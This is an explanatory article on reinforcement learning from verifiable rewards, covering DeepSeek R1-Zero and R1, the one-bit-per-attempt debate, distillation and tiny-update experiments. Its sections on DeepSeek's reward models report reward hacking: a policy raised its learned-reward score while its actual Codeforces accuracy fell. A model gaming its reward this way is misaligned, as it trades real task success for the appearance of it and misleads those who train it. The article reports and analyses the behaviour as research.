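During training, R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-question contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model made 16 attempts at each question and gave the most common answer, accuracy reached 86.7%. Most of the improvement on MATH came on hard problems. Accuracy on the hardest of its five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels reached 90% to 95% early in training and stayed there.

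The model's reasoning also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a skill that emerged without anyone teaching it. Part of the change may simply be due to a higher length limit. At step 8,200 they raised the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and length jumped at that point.

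Pretraining had also exposed the model to a lot of human reasoning. DeepSeek says its pretraining text contained substantial mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages held answers written by OpenAI's models. According to the *Nature* supplement, this prepared the model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen. The starting accuracy of 15.6% supports this account, because a model that never solved a problem would have received no accuracy rewards to learn from.

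Memorised answers could also explain a high score. DeepSeek took its mathematics training problems from competitions held before 2023 and removed text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with test questions, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. The pretraining data runs to July 2024, months after that year's AIME, so it could include discussions of the exam. The 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad is a better check because it took place after July. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so memorisation is unlikely to explain much of its ability.

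### What the $294,000 covers

The *Nature* supplement calculates the cost of training from the hours used on the H800, a graphics processor that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating examples for supervised fine-tuning of R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

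R1-Zero's share works out to 512 GPUs running for about 198 hours. Each attempt took a little over a minute of one GPU's time and cost about four cents, including the updates. For comparison, Tülu 3's largest run with verifiable rewards took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 11,800 GPU-hours.

The total of $294,000 leaves out most of what it would cost to build R1 from scratch. The largest omission is the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If R1-Zero's attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took roughly 10^22 operations, or 0.3% as many. The total also excludes salaries, annotators, the collection of problems and their answers, and trial runs of a 30-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek ran on other GPUs.

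### Why DeepSeek avoided reward models for reasoning

Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them during long training runs. A reward model may give an answer a higher score because its tone is confident, whereas tone can't affect the result when a program checks the answer. A developer can retrain the reward model as the policy changes, but this takes a lot of computing and complicates the training.

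Their published evidence comes from the helpfulness reward model that they later used for R1. In a training run of about 700 steps, the policy's average score from the reward model kept rising while the share of Codeforces problems it solved fell.

This is a clear example of reward hacking, but it supports only part of DeepSeek's argument. The reward model judged general helpfulness and had not been trained to recognise correct programs. DeepSeekMath's reward model was trained on answers marked by a program, and training against it improved accuracy on every mathematics benchmark that Shao and colleagues tested. But that run constrained the model much more tightly, with a KL penalty 40 times as strong as R1-Zero's and attempts of at most 1,024 tokens. No published work has tested whether a reward model for correctness would have stayed reliable over R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, so there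 is little reason to risk using one where an exact check is available.

A verifier doesn't prevent every problem of this kind. When Lambert and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score over all benchmarks usually fell. They report no cases in these runs where the policy earned reward for wrong answers from the mathematics checker, but it lost other abilities during training.

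DeepSeek also tried process reward models, which score each step of a solution and could show the policy where an attempt went wrong. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces the development of R1 through its original report, lists the reasons DeepSeek abandoned them. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and an intermediate step is hard to check for correctness. A learned model that scores steps is also prone to reward hacking and needs retraining. R1-Zero therefore learned only from scores for whole attempts.

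### What came back in R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also poor at writing and other tasks outside its training. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, again starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1's four training stages involved both people and reward models.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on thousands of examples of reasoning. R1-Zero made several attempts at each problem, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model used these versions as examples to rewrite the rest, and people checked the results. The researchers say they did this mainly for the product, because users like reasoning that reads like a person's thoughts. They also warn that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

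In the second stage, R1 learned from verifiers as R1-Zero had, with an additional reward equal to the share of its words that were in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered programming scores.

The third stage was another round of supervised fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples. For about 600,000 of them, the model from the second stage attempted reasoning problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct attempts. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek reused some of these from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model. For some of the tasks, DeepSeek-V3 wrote out reasoning before the answer, and annotators checked the reasoning for accuracy.

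Only the last stage used preferences. It had 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, with verifiers for the reasoning problems and two reward models for everything else. The preference rewards applied only in the final 400 steps, because Guo and colleagues found that training with them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which DeepSeek-V3 compared instead of people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, since AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear difference, so the 66,000 pairs required at least 264,000 AI judgements. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to prefer long ones.

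The safety reward model was trained on 106,000 answers, each labelled safe or unsafe according to written guidelines. The paper doesn't specify whether people or a model applied them. If people did, R1's training used more human judgements on safety alone than InstructGPT's training used rankings.

The scores after each stage show what each kind of training contributed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to those of another model.

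| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1 after the first reasoning examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1 after training with verifiers | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1 after the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 after the final stage | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

A few thousand examples, some edited by hand, accounted for most of the difference between R1-Zero and R1 in following instructions. Training with verifiers then restored much of the lost performance in mathematics but barely changed the score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following. The largest gain on AlpacaEval came in the final stage, which used preference rewards. R1-Zero still beat R1 on some hard tests, scoring 88.1% against 78.8% on the Chinese mathematics olympiad and 75.8% against 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

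The gain from training on preferences may be smaller than it looks. DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 pairs using the prompt format of ArenaHard, a benchmark on which R1 improved from 75.6% to 92.3% in the final stage. A version of GPT-4 judges the answers on both ArenaHard and AlpacaEval, so R1 had in effect been trained to satisfy a similar judge. Guo and colleagues give no comparable human ratings for each stage.

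### Verifiable rewards in the open models of 2026

Developers of open models now routinely use verifiers wherever a program can check the work, and they differ mainly in how they handle other tasks. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, used a variant of GRPO to train its Mellum 2 model only on prompts with a clear automatic check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says JetBrains therefore chose verifiable rewards over RLHF, because noise from a reward model could have obscured the useful signal. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used verifiable rewards to improve how its model works with tools.

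DeepSeek has since gone further than it did with R1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company used GRPO to train separate specialist models for different fields, with rules or tests to check answers where that was easy. For other tasks, the policy itself graded attempts against a written rubric, instead of a reward model that outputs a single score. DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model. The combined model wrote its own attempts, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

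DeepSeek reports that the new grading method needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". It doesn't give a number, so nobody outside the company can compare how much human judgement V4 used with how much R1 or InstructGPT used.

### The five counts for R1-Zero and R1

The figures for R1 include R1-Zero's run where DeepSeek's accounts allow it, because R1's first training examples came from R1-Zero.

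| | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | None | An unpublished number of checks on training examples, and possibly 106,000 safety labels. DeepSeek-V3 judged the 66,000 preference pairs. |
| Human-written problems or answers | About 88,000 problems with answers or tests, although programs generated some of the logic puzzles | The same problems, about 78,000 general prompts, the hand-edited reasoning, and an unknown share of 200,000 examples on other tasks |
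| Attempts generated | About 5.3 million | R1-Zero's 5.3 million, about 870,000 in the final stage if it kept the batch size of 512, and an unpublished number in between |
| Computation | 101,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 10^22 operations at 5,000 tokens per attempt | 147,000 GPU-hours |
| Money | $202,000 for computing, with no published figure for the problems | $294,000 for computing, with no published figure for the problems or annotators |

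## The argument that reinforcement learning gains at most one bit per attempt

R1-Zero needed no preference labels, but it wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning for each right-or-wrong reward. Critics consider this a very inefficient way to learn. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, while a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. The same limit applies when a person picks the better of two answers, so the criticism covers RLHF as well as verifiable rewards.

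In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning offers a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pretraining.

### From 3 bits per token to a millionth of a bit

GPT-4 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. If all of them were equally likely, learning which one came next would provide about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, and once a model has learned these frequencies, each new token provides about 11 bits. The preceding text makes the next token even more predictable, so Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

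In reinforcement learning, the single bit arrives only at the end of an attempt. DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem when it came out, and an updated version used 23,000, so Ord assumes that an attempt takes at least 10,000 tokens. Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, need far more. The evaluation group METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. Ord guesses that such a task takes about a million output tokens.

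| Training | Most information per token | Pretraining's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 3 bits | – |
| Attempts of 10,000 tokens | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times |
| Attempts of a million tokens | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times |

The same arithmetic applies to R1-Zero. DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at 3 bits per token. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, about 8 million times fewer than pretraining. Reinforcement learning also used only about 0.3% as many operations, so pretraining supplied about 25,000 times as many bits per operation.

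Longer attempts make the ratio worse. The average length of R1-Zero's attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps, total computing grows with the square of that number, so taking 10 times as many steps requires 100 times as much computing.

Ord warns that these figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, whereas much of pretraining goes into learning details like the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

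Reinforcement learning has worked, but Ord suspects that the skills it produces are narrow. DeepMind had a program that was superhuman at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. He expects language models to keep improving at the skills developers train, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. R1's training with verifiers fits this pattern, since it raised accuracy on AIME by 15 points and the score for following instructions by only 0.3. However, two scores from one model are weak evidence.

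### Why changing billions of parameters doesn't add bits

Each update changes billions of parameters, which might seem to involve much more than one bit. John Schulman gives a short proof that it doesn't in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from an AI company. The policy-gradient update for one attempt, G, is the attempt's advantage A times a gradient. That gradient depends only on the policy and the text it wrote, so it would be the same whatever the verifier decided. The verdict affects only the advantage A. If R is the rule that assigns rewards, which the policy doesn't know, then

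I(G; R) ≤ H(A)

where I(G; R) is the information the update contains about R, given all the training so far, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage. With a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed average to subtract, A has two possible values, so its entropy is at most one bit. The blog post *sft v rl* (2025) compares the gradient to a long lever and the reward to the small force that moves it.

The limit is even tighter for a group of attempts at one problem. Suppose 16 attempts give M different answers and only one answer can be right. Then there are M + 1 possible results, because either one of the M answers is correct or none is. *sft v rl* proves that the group therefore supplies at most log2(M + 1) bits about the correct answer, or 4.1 bits if all 16 answers differ. R1-Zero trained on 332,800 such groups, so this limit would reduce its maximum from 5.3 million bits to about 1.4 million. Programming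 problems are an exception, since many programs can pass the same tests.

In RLHF, the reward model can score any number of attempts to several decimal places, but its scores contain no more information about people's preferences than the labels it was trained on. InstructGPT's labels contained at most about 610,000 bits. They may have contained much less, for instance if the labellers were hardly paying attention, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out.

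Schulman limits the claim to policy gradients. An algorithm that also learned to predict what happens after each action could extract more information from an attempt. For example, a coding agent may see dozens of error messages before failing a test, but a policy gradient method learns only from the final score.

### Most attempts at a hard problem carry far less than one bit

An attempt yields a full bit only if the model has an even chance of success. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a model new to a task almost always fails, so it gets much less than a bit from each attempt, and that critics who count tokens per attempt miss this half of the problem.

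| Pass rate | Average information per attempt | Attempts per bit | Chance that 16 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0.002% |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 12 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 88 | 98% |

The last column is the chance that all 16 attempts fail, (1 − p)^16, where p is the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, it is about 0.85. When all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from GRPO about how to get the answer right. With attempts of 10,000 tokens, gaining one bit takes about 120,000 tokens at a pass rate of 1% and nearly 900,000 at 0.1%.

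In Patel's example, a model has to continue the words "The sky is". Supervised training shows it that the next word is "blue". If the model previously gave "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000, it gains 16.6 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model would guess "halcyon", learn that this is wrong, and still have nearly 100,000 words to choose from. A guess with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being right yields about 0.0002 bits on average.

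He adds that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing, so most of the computing is used while attempts provide almost no information. This step is less secure because the scaling laws behind it describe how prediction error falls during pretraining, and pass rates under reinforcement learning may behave differently.

Developers can avoid the worst of the problem by starting from a capable model and choosing tasks it sometimes completes. R1-Zero's base model already solved 15.6% of AIME problems. If every training problem had that pass rate, each attempt would provide 0.62 bits, and only 7% of groups of 16 attempts would have no successes. Programs that learn board games by playing against themselves have a similar advantage, because an equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near 50%.

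### A test with very small updates

If rewards supply so little information, a small number of trainable parameters should be enough to store it. Schulman and colleagues tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own parameters and trains a small addition to them. Each matrix of parameters W becomes

W′ = W + c · BA

where c is a constant and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. The rank is the number of columns in B, which is also the number of rows in A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers, and LoRA at rank 1 adjusts 8,192. For the whole of Llama-3.1-8B, rank 1 comes to about 3 million trainable parameters, or 0.04% of the model.

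The researchers trained this model on about 10,000 problems from MATH, with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards could supply at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 update reached the same peak accuracy as full training on both MATH and GSM8K. The researchers chose Llama because Qwen's pretraining data had already improved its mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They did use an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for a larger test, with harder problems and attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. The learning curves for small updates and full training were again almost identical, and with both methods the model began to check its own work and backtrack.

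In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the small updates kept up with full training at first and then fell behind. The lower their rank, the sooner they fell behind, as if they had run out of capacity. This difference from reinforcement learning is the article's best evidence that rewards supply less information than example texts do. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a library for training language models, uses the one-bit limit to explain why low ranks are enough for reinforcement learning.

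Small updates might also be enough because pretraining has already taught the model how to solve the problems. Reinforcement learning would then only have to make it do so more often, which may take only a small change however much information the rewards carry. Both explanations may be true. Later experiments, described in the next section, made the updates far smaller.

The article also cites research showing that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, the rank-1 update could store about 6 million bits, roughly 20 times what the rewards could supply. The same research casts doubt on part of Ord's calculation. He checked his 3 bits per token against GPT-4, which he takes to have about a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, but he allowed about 30 bits per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token.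 That is still 2,000 times the most a model could learn per token from reinforcement learning with attempts of 10,000 tokens.

### Few bits, but about the goal

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, accepts the count of bits but thinks it explains little. He argued in July 2026 that most of the bits in pretraining are about which word comes next, while the bits from a reward are about whether the model did what the developer wanted. A training text pushes the parameters in many directions unrelated to the task, so rewards, in Millidge's terms, have a much higher signal-to-noise ratio.

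His main evidence is how quickly models improve. Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, and it can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in hundreds to thousands of steps. Ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. But reinforcement learning steps can be large. Ten steps the size of R1-Zero's contain 5,120 attempts, or about 26 million tokens if each attempt is 5,000 tokens long. The speed is less surprising when counted in tokens, but at most one bit per attempt gives only 5,120 bits, which is still very little information for a visible improvement.

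Millidge also points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning, although it gives the model a target at every token. This supports him less than it seems to, because the model wrote those attempts itself and the only new information is which of them succeeded. *sft v rl* notes that this limits the information gained to about one bit per attempt, the same as for reinforcement learning.

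Millidge and the critics agree on where reinforcement learning stops working. He thinks it can teach only what is a few bits away from what the pretrained model can already do, and could never teach a model a language from scratch. This would explain why older systems, which had no pretraining, needed enormous amounts of play to learn simple Atari games.

Experiments with random rewards show how close a better policy can be to the starting one. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on the same attempts at arithmetic problems, with a random reward for each attempt. One version came from the end of general pretraining and the other from soon afterwards, when the model had begun to train on more focused material.

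| Who wrote the attempts | Which version learned from them | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Accuracy after the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

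These rewards carried no information about which answers were right, so the number of bits in the reward can't be the only thing that determines how much a model improves. The starting model and the prompt also matter. When Mao and colleagues replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best run of a slightly later version still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

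However, random rewards are a poor way to train. The run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the average gain in its row, and the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points each. Choosing the best of 16 runs by its test score also uses up to 4 bits of information about correctness.

### What a worked solution is worth

Ord's figure of 3 bits per token counts everything unpredictable in a text, including details that don't matter to the task. *sft v rl* collects several researchers' objections to comparisons of this kind. Ahmad Beirami argues that the useful information in a worked solution doesn't depend on its length. If a model's own attempts succeed with probability α, a correct solution in a simplified setting provides log2(1/α) bits of useful information, because it identifies one of the rare texts that work.

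A solution of 10,000 tokens contains 30,000 bits at 3 bits per token, but only 6.6 bits by Beirami's measure if the problem has a pass rate of 1%. At that pass rate, one of the model's own attempts yields 0.081 bits on average. The solution therefore provides as much information as about 370,000 attempts by the first measure, and about 80 by the second.

Rishabh Agarwal objects that a reward should change the model more when it confirms a one-in-a-million solution than when it confirms a one-in-ten solution. This is correct, since the rare success provides 20 bits and the common one 3.3, and GRPO does give rare successes a larger weight. But the average over all attempts stays below one bit, because finding the rare solution takes about a million attempts. An expert who writes the solution down provides the same 20 bits without the search.

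Susan Zhang replies that developers choose to give one verdict per attempt. If each token were marked right or wrong, an attempt of T tokens could provide up to T bits. But it is hard to find something that can judge single tokens.

### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation uses a stronger language model for this. Kevin Lu describes the method in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025). The model under training, the student, writes an attempt. The teacher then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The advantage of token y_t is

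A_t = log π_teacher(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_student(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_<t is the part of the attempt before that token. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −2.3 and the token becomes less probable. If the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is +0.47.

In ordinary distillation, the student imitates the teacher's texts. Those texts don't show how to recover from mistakes the teacher never makes, and one early mistake can lead the student into situations it has never seen. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own mistakes. In Lu's example, a question about ice cubes in a frying pan has the answer zero, because they melt, but the student treats it as an arithmetic problem. The teacher gives the lowest scores to the tokens where the student's reasoning starts to go wrong. It doesn't penalise the final answer, which follows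 predictably from that reasoning.

The developers of Qwen3 compared the method with reinforcement learning on a model that had already learned from a teacher's texts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher's texts | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not published |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

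To test the speed more directly, Lu trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps. Distillation also worked with shorter attempts and fewer of them per step, so overall it needed 50 to 100 times less computing than reinforcement learning.

That figure leaves out the computing used to train the teacher, which took 70 steps of reinforcement learning. Lu interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning spends most of its computing searching for a good strategy, which another model can learn quickly once it has been found. The method therefore saves the most computing when a developer already has a teacher or wants to train many students. It can also combine teachers, as DeepSeek did when it merged the specialists behind V4. If no available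 model can solve a problem, a developer still has to run the search.

The speed-up is also much smaller than the increase in information. Scores for every token of a long attempt could carry thousands of times as many bits as one verdict, but the student needed only seven to ten times fewer steps. *Relaxed On-Policy Distillation* gives a likely reason. Most tokens receive a score near zero, while a few large penalties dominate the updates and can suppress plausible reasoning. Using the teacher's scores selectively worked better than applying them evenly.

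### Computation per bit and human work per bit

Ord's argument is about the computing each bit requires, not the human work. A verifier's verdict on an agent's attempt can require a million tokens, but nobody has to do any work at the time. For a preference label, a person has to compare two answers, even if each is only one sentence long.

The computing and the human work needed for each bit can move in opposite directions. As R1-Zero's attempts grew longer, each bit took more computing but no extra human work. DeepSeek also generated about 60 attempts for each of its 88,000 problems. This took about 60 times as much computing as one attempt per problem, but it raised the most that a problem could contribute from 1 bit to 60, or about 15 by the stricter limit for groups. A preference comparison contributes at most one bit, but choosing between two answers takes much less time than writing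 an olympiad problem. An expert's worked solution takes a few hours of human work but can save the computing needed for a very large number of failed attempts.

Patel's later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), argues that human work remains essential. He describes reinforcement learning as a way to produce synthetic data: developers use computing power to find correct attempts, often with hundreds or thousands of tries per task. The model must already have some chance of success, and Patel writes that this takes at least hundreds of experts for each skill, who write example answers and grading rubrics and explain their reasoning. He doesn't explain the number, but the need for such experts follows from his earlier point about pass rates. When a model almost never succeeds, extra attempts add little, and it needs easier problems, worked solutions or a better teacher.

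Once the model sometimes succeeds, a developer can get more bits with computing alone. In RLHF, extra attempts scored by the same reward model add no information about people's preferences beyond what was in the labels. The one-bit limit is therefore a good reason to expect training with verifiers to use a lot of computing and depend heavily on pretraining, but no reason to expect it to need more human work than RLHF.

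## Training on one problem, or on none written by people

R1-Zero trained on about 88,000 problems with known answers. Later experiments with small models used far fewer, and some used only problems that a model had written. These experiments raise the question of how much of the improvement comes from the training problems and how much from abilities the model already had.

### One question about a sail

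Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, on only the question about wind pressure on a sail. They repeated the experiment with other single problems and with larger sets. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

| Training problems | Steps | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| The sail question | 1,860 | 74.0% | 16.7% |
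| One geometry question | 1,940 | 74.4% | 17.1% |
| Both questions | 2,000 | 76.0% | 17.9% |
| 1,209 mixed problems | 1,160 | 75.2% | 18.8% |
| 7,500 problems from MATH | 1,160 | 75.4% | 20.4% |

Each score is the best that the model reached on that test during training, which slightly inflates the scores in every trained row. The number of steps is for the MATH-500 score.

Other problems work too, not only the sail question. Wang and colleagues trained on 14 problems, one at a time, and 12 of them raised the MATH-500 score by 28 to 38 points. The model almost never earned a reward on the other two, because one had a wrong answer key and the other was too hard. Even so, training on them raised the score by 18 and 9 points.

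Training on one problem also improved results in other subjects. Training on the geometry question improved every area of MATH-500 and raised the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered the ARC-Easy score to 42.2%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* reports that one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects worked even better.

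### Why one problem keeps teaching

The policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so 1,024 attempts at the same question produce 1,024 different texts. Before training, the model usually set up the sail problem correctly but then gave many different values for the cube root of 2,048, including 4, 10.95, 12.7 and 13. Training compares these attempts and makes whatever the successful ones have in common more likely.

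Accuracy on the sail question came close to 100% before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. Rare failures are enough to keep the updates going. If 99% of attempts succeed, about 10 of the 128 groups of eight attempts still contain a failure, and those groups have nonzero advantages.

Variety among the attempts also matters. The training objective included an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points to the average, and sampling more randomly added another 0.8.

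By step 1,860, the model's attempts at the sail question mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. It had overfitted that one problem, but its answers to test questions were still normal and mostly right.

Wang and colleagues then changed the answer that earned the reward.

| What the training rewarded | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| "12.8", the answer in the key | 74.8% |
| "12.7", the correct answer | 73.4% |
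| "4", a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| A large number that the model never gives | 64.4% |
| Only varied output, with no reward for any answer | 63.4% |

The run in the last row took just 20 steps. It gained 27 points, compared with 39 with the original key, so about 70% of the improvement required no information about the right answer. The untrained model often failed to answer. On one test question, it repeated the question and then wrote "Highlight" over and over. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain to fixing such faults, both when training on some of the single problems and when training on the full set of 1,209.

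Other models gained less. Training on the sail question raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score on the six tests from 17.5% to 19.0%, while training on the 1,209 problems raised it to 19.8%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, one problem added 6.9 points and 16 problems added 10.5. This model had fewer formatting errors to fix, which may be why additional problems helped it more.

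### Changing 13 numbers

A problem that mostly corrects habits shouldn't require large changes to the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small the change can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, reduces the LoRA updates of the previous section to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … )Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original matrix W and describe the directions in which it acts most strongly. TinyLoRA keeps only two of these directions. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many matrices in the model can share. Adjusting any one of these numbers changes the whole model in a way fixed before training.

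The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the set of school problems, with GRPO and with supervised fine-tuning.

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. Training even a single number with reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about 4 points. Supervised fine-tuning needed an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Morris and colleagues, like Millidge, think that rewards carry less irrelevant detail than example texts. They also suspect that the model only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers.

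The result looks more dramatic than it is because the starting score is 76%. Another table in the paper takes its untrained scores from a different group's tests, and there the same model starts at 88.2% on GSM8K and reaches 91.8% after training 13 numbers. Harder tests give better evidence. After training on difficult MATH problems, the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when the whole model was trained.

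Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, and barely improved with fewer than five. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters than smaller ones.

Finding a tiny update still takes a lot of data. The GSM8K runs went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem per pass, for a total of 90,000 attempts. Bridgewater's *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) used TinyLoRA to compress the results of training into a few kilobytes. An update that small has little room to memorise its training problems, so the researchers could prove minimum accuracies on new problems of the same kind. These minimums were 9% to 51% above the untrained model's measured accuracy, but the proofs relied on 439,000 to 2.5 million training prompts per field.

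### Choosing a fifth of the problems

Most developers want to train on fewer problems, but not on just one. *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose them. A program first compares the model's internal representations of the problems and keeps a varied set in which each problem is typical of many others. The model then attempts these, and the program selects mostly those of medium difficulty. During training, the program skips problems on which the model's recent attempts have shown little useful variety, but occasionally returns to neglected ones.

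The table shows average accuracy on five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Untrained | All problems | Random 20% | Chosen 20%, with 40% of the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, trained on R1's texts | 52.8% | 61.7% | 56.3% | 61.1% |
| Llama 8B, trained on R1's texts | 48.3% | 58.2% | 52.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.7% | 37.3% | 29.4% | 36.6% |

Training took a little over half as long as with all the problems. Training on the random 20% gave much worse results, although the model made as many attempts at them as it did in full training, so repetition alone doesn't make up for badly chosen problems.

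The method saves more computing than human work, because someone has to collect the full set of problems before a program can choose from it. But the first step uses only the questions, so a developer could have people write answers only for the problems that step keeps.

### Rewards that say nothing about the answer

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further than changing one answer key. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including a random one. Shao and colleagues reported these gains on MATH-500:

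| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| An answer in the right format | 13.8 |

The same rewards often did not improve Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam written after the model's release.

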